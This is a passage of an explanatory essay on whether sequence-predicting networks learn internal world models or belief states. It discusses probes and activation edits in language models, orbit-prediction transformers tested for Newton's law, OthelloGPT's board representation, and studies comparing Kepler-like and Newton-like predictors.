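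If random symbols sometimes replace the real ones, an observer can't tell which symbols are genuine. This uncertainty links the five processes, so separate beliefs about each are no longer enough. Even so, the networks were using about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At high noise levels they later added more, which improved their predictions.

These results make the theory less definite, because the data alone no longer determine which beliefs a network should represent. They also don't rule out the rival explanation based on next-symbol predictions. The researchers acknowledge that in all five processes, each belief corresponds to exactly one prediction for that process's next output.

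### Beliefs in language models

Dai and colleagues also gave sequences from 75 hidden Markov processes to language models trained on ordinary text. The models had to infer the process from the prompt, and their predictions generally approached the Bayesian optimum as the prompt grew longer. In Qwen3-1.7B, a linear probe recovered the correct belief, and copying the belief from a run on one sequence into a run on another usually changed the output as predicted.

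The exceptions show why both tests are necessary. For a source that changes state slowly and outputs noisy symbols, probes recovered the belief in Qwen's first three layers, but replacing even the complete activation vector there didn't steer the output. Probes also recovered the belief in OLMo-2-1B, but interventions failed altogether. OLMo predicted these sequences poorly, though, so even a perfectly transferred activation could have given the wrong output.

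Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate optimal step-by-step inference with weighted combinations of recent symbols, rather than carrying it out. Among the approximate methods they compared, intermediate values from this method steered the output best. But the value they used from this method was its next-symbol prediction, which is closer to the output than a belief about hidden states is, so the successful steering is weak evidence that the models compute their answers this way.

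Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, ran the test on text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction. A new model with 110 million parameters then trained on the text alone. A linear probe recovered the belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. A control model trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere scored 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score doesn't depend on learning the ring.

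The average activations for the eight directions distinguish the models better. Of 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted the first model's averages best, but it ranked near the middle for the control. Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, so that traces of a previous direction could not create the ring. The result is good evidence that the model learned how the hidden variable changes, but not that it uses the ring to predict text.

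In models trained on ordinary text, nobody knows the true hidden states, so researchers have to search for beliefs without a prediction of their shape. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Only one group supported the belief theory in tests of both prediction and intervention, and the paper calls its findings preliminary. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models' beliefs about the mean and spread of a set of numbers lie on curved surfaces, which take several linear probes to read. A search for a single flat triangle would miss such beliefs.

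When researchers do know which belief a model should have, they can change that belief and check whether the model's decision changes. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tests this on models that recommend options according to a user's preferences. Inserting a different belief about the preferences changed the recommendations, while inserting a random vector barely changed them. But the edits had to be large, so the models may not normally reach their recommendations through this belief alone.

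## Does a network that predicts orbits use Newton's law?

A planet's orbit is also a sequence with a state that researchers can calculate, consisting of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the planet and its sun. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how a network that predicts orbits learns something new, rather than looking for this state in its activations. In the 17th century, Kepler could predict orbits accurately by treating them as ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation gives the same orbits, but it also explains why they are ellipses and applies to tides and cannonballs. A network that relies on Newton's law should therefore easily learn other quantities that depend on it.

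Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a token, so that the network could predict positions as a language model predicts words. The network's squared error when predicting 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

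### The inductive bias probe

Many rules can fit a small set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of those rules rather than others. The inductive bias probe tests whether a network tends to learn rules that depend only on the state, as defined by a given theory. In a simple case, the state is the position of a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2.

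1. The researcher gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, and labels 100 sequences by where they end.
2. A copy of the pretrained network is fine-tuned on these examples and then predicts labels for other sequences.
3. The researcher repeats this with 100 sets of labels, starting from a fresh copy each time.
4. The researcher compares the predictions for pairs of sequences. If the network generalises by position, two sequences that end in the same place should always get the same label. Two that end in different places should agree only half of the time.

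This test gives one score for treating equal states alike and another for telling different states apart. Both scores are 1 for a perfect learner and 0 for an uninformative one. On the five-position task, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, respectively, and an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both models made only legal moves, which requires determining when the walker reaches an end.

For orbits, the labels were random linear functions of the state. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an oracle, a simple learner that received the true state as input. If the network generalised from the state, its predictions for two orbits would be close whenever the oracle's were. But the network often made similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions for similar states often differed.

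### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as F = G·m1·m2/r², where m1 and m2 are the masses and r is the distance between them. They used the orbits of the solar system's eight planets and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. They scaled each orbit's forces so that the largest had length 1, which removes the masses from the problem, but the network's predictions were still poor.

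In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in 9,000 systems and tested it on 1,000 others, revealing two true values in each test system. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of the network's predictions:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/r + m2) |
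| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m1)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m1)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. More likely, no short formula fits its predictions well, so the search returns a different poor fit each time.

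The oracle's predictions led to Newton's law in all five samples, although the oracle contains no law of gravity. It finds the two training examples with the most similar states and uses their forces. Passing the test therefore requires the right variables but doesn't require the law itself. The network's failure suggests that fine-tuning did not give it usable versions of these variables.

The original training data was also missing one of the variables, the planet's own mass. This mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit in these simulations, so the network couldn't have inferred it from positions. The two revealed values per system partly compensate for this. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably, but the search again found a nonsensical formula, m1/e^r.

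They ran a smaller version of the test on three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. Each prompt included ten force values per system but didn't say what the numbers were. Most of the predictions were poor, although these models could presumably have stated Newton's law. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a language model worked out from simulated data that gravity in an artificial world was inversely proportional to distance rather than to distance squared. That model had been asked to find a law, which is a different task from applying one unprompted.

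### The board inside an Othello network

Earlier research on the board game Othello had suggested the opposite. Players take turns placing discs and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games, written as lists of moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of the training data.

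Non-linear probes could read whether a square was black, white or empty with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probe read one square differently, and the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when that board couldn't arise in a legal game.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network uses a simpler code, which represents whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for this was up to 99.6% accurate. Adding a single direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc. This edit reduced the average difference between the network's predictions and the legal moves on the altered board from 2.72 moves to 0.10.

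A probe could get many squares right using only information about which squares had been played. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore uses as its baseline a board on which no disc ever flips. The linear probe's accuracy of 0.99 is 92% of the way from this baseline to a perfect score, so the network must have computed most of the flips.

Later analysts asked how OthelloGPT computes the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post, presents evidence that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, but doesn't rule out a more general algorithm as well. One commenter suggests that such a collection may be close to the best this architecture can do. An eight-layer transformer can't update the board one move at a time over a game of up to 60 moves, because each move would need its own layer. Whatever method the network uses to compute the board, the edits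 still show that it uses the result.

Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the network often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board. It may therefore have a way to predict moves without the complete board. Edits to its representation of the board still worked at that stage, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network may combine several methods.

### What the probe found on Othello

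Vafa and colleagues applied the inductive bias probe to Othello by giving each board a random label. The table shows three of the five types of network they tested. The networks without pretraining started from random weights and learned only from the labelled examples. The last column gives each network's accuracy on a separate task, judging which colour has more discs.

| Network | Pretrained on Othello | Treats equal boards alike | Tells different boards apart | Accuracy on majority colour |
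| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple recurrent network | no | 0.228 | 0.990 | 75.5% |
| Simple recurrent network | yes | 0.632 | 0.797 | 79.2% |
| Transformer | no | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Transformer | yes | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |
| Mamba-2 | no | 0.468 | 0.896 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2 | yes | 0.653 | 0.694 | 97.0% |

Pretraining did not improve the transformer's probe scores, and it made the network worse at telling boards apart. Vafa and colleagues take this as evidence that the board doesn't guide what the network learns next. But pretraining cut the transformer's errors on majority colour from 24.6% to 4.4%. It also helped on two other tasks that depend on the board, so something the network learned from Othello clearly carried over.

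The random labels may explain part of the difference. Two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels, but a network that generalises from individual squares would tend to give them the same label, which would lower its score. The boards in the test were also unusually similar, because they all came from 210 ten-move openings that lead to the same position.

Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better probe scores do better on the three board tasks. They combine the two scores into a ratio and report that its correlations with accuracy range in size from 0.48 to 0.96, but they omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores shows that all three are negative. The recurrent network without pretraining has the highest ratio, yet it labels boards almost at random and does badly on all three tasks. The Othello results therefore don't support using the ratio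 to predict how well a network will learn new tasks.

### Stored, used and still ignored

Edits and the inductive bias probe can give different answers because they test different things. An edit keeps the weights fixed and shows whether the network's move predictions depend on the stored board. The probe fine-tunes the network on new examples and shows which information it uses to fit them. Fine-tuning can use the stored board, but it can also use the moves played and the legal next moves, which the network's activations also contain.

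Pretraining shaped the last layer to predict legal moves, which doesn't require distinguishing boards that allow the same moves. The probe results fit this explanation. The pretrained transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to predict the whole board, its incorrect predictions often had the same legal moves as the true board. However, boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common, which could produce the same pattern.

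Storage, use and further learning come apart in other networks too:

- *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer Othello network whose activations contain the board, although editing it does not change the moves as expected. In a four-layer network, the edits work.
- *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) tested language models on unfamiliar block-stacking problems. Some of them became much worse at giving valid actions a higher probability than invalid ones, but probes could still tell the two apart from the activations.
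- Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that control simple machines, such as a pole on a cart. Some performed well although their internal forecasts were poor. When the researchers made one type of agent plan with its forecasts alone, its performance dropped sharply on two of three tasks that it had learned from images.

A stored state can also help with later learning. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers on Rubik's Cube and found that those with better representations of the cube gained more from later reinforcement learning. They explicitly trained some of these networks to predict the cube's state, whereas the Othello networks only predicted moves.

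### Does fine-tuning change what it tests?

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a poor result might reflect the new training rather than the mechanism that predicted orbits. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that fine-tuning only adds "thin wrappers" around what a network already represents. If so, the original mechanism may remain intact, but the wrapper may not use it. A network could therefore use Newton's law to predict positions and still fail to learn forces from a few examples.

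This objection matters less for the question Vafa and colleagues ask, because they define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, so fine-tuning is part of what they want to test. The objection matters more for whether the original network implements Newton's law. A direct test would swap a variable such as the sun's mass between two runs and check whether the predicted orbit changes as the law requires. None of the studies described here ran this test.

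A shortage of fine-tuning data only partly explains these results. On Othello, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 raised the transformer's score for telling boards apart from 0.36 to 0.85, but lowered its score for treating equal boards alike from 0.86 to 0.58. On orbits, the network failed to learn the force even from 9,000 systems.

### Kepler or Newton?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the training set-up. Calculating a force requires accurate distances, but with 7,000 separate tokens per coordinate, the network starts with no information about which positions are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe on the token embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four clusters. The network's good predictions suggest that later layers recover some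 of the missing information, but Liu and colleagues looked only at the embeddings.

They trained new transformers on simpler data and made three changes:

1. The network received and predicted continuous coordinates instead of tokens.
2. They added noise to past positions during training, so that small errors would not build up when the network predicted many steps ahead.
3. They reduced the number of past positions that the network could use, in the extreme case to two.

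Two positions are enough for Newton's law if the sun's mass is known and the time step Δt is small:

next ≈ 2·current − previous − Δt²·GM·current/r³

Here M is the mass of the sun, which sits at the origin. On a circular orbit with r = 1, GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, a planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one step. The formula gives its next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Kepler's approach instead fits an ellipse to many past positions and continues along it.

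| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The first two changes led to a network that seems to fit ellipses, and only the third led to one that seems to calculate forces. The networks given more past positions also predicted orbits better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone therefore does not favor Newton's method.

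The R² for the force is weaker evidence than it looks. By the formula above, each component of the force is approximately a weighted sum of three successive positions, so a linear probe could recover it from any network that keeps the last two positions and accurately predicts the next, however it makes that prediction. The probes for the force's strength are better evidence, because strength is not a weighted sum of positions. Liu and colleagues did not edit the force or fine-tune their networks on new tasks, so we don't know whether these networks would pass the tests that the original network failed.

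The sun's mass is also fixed in their data, whereas it varies tenfold in the simulations by Vafa and colleagues. A network given only two positions can't determine an unknown mass, so it could not predict the orbits in those simulations accurately.

In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu interprets the original network as having learned Kepler's laws. However, the evidence for ellipses comes from the new networks, and nobody has shown the same for the original. Liu also suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones. Paths in chaotic systems aren't ellipses, so Kepler's method would fail on them while Newton's would still work.
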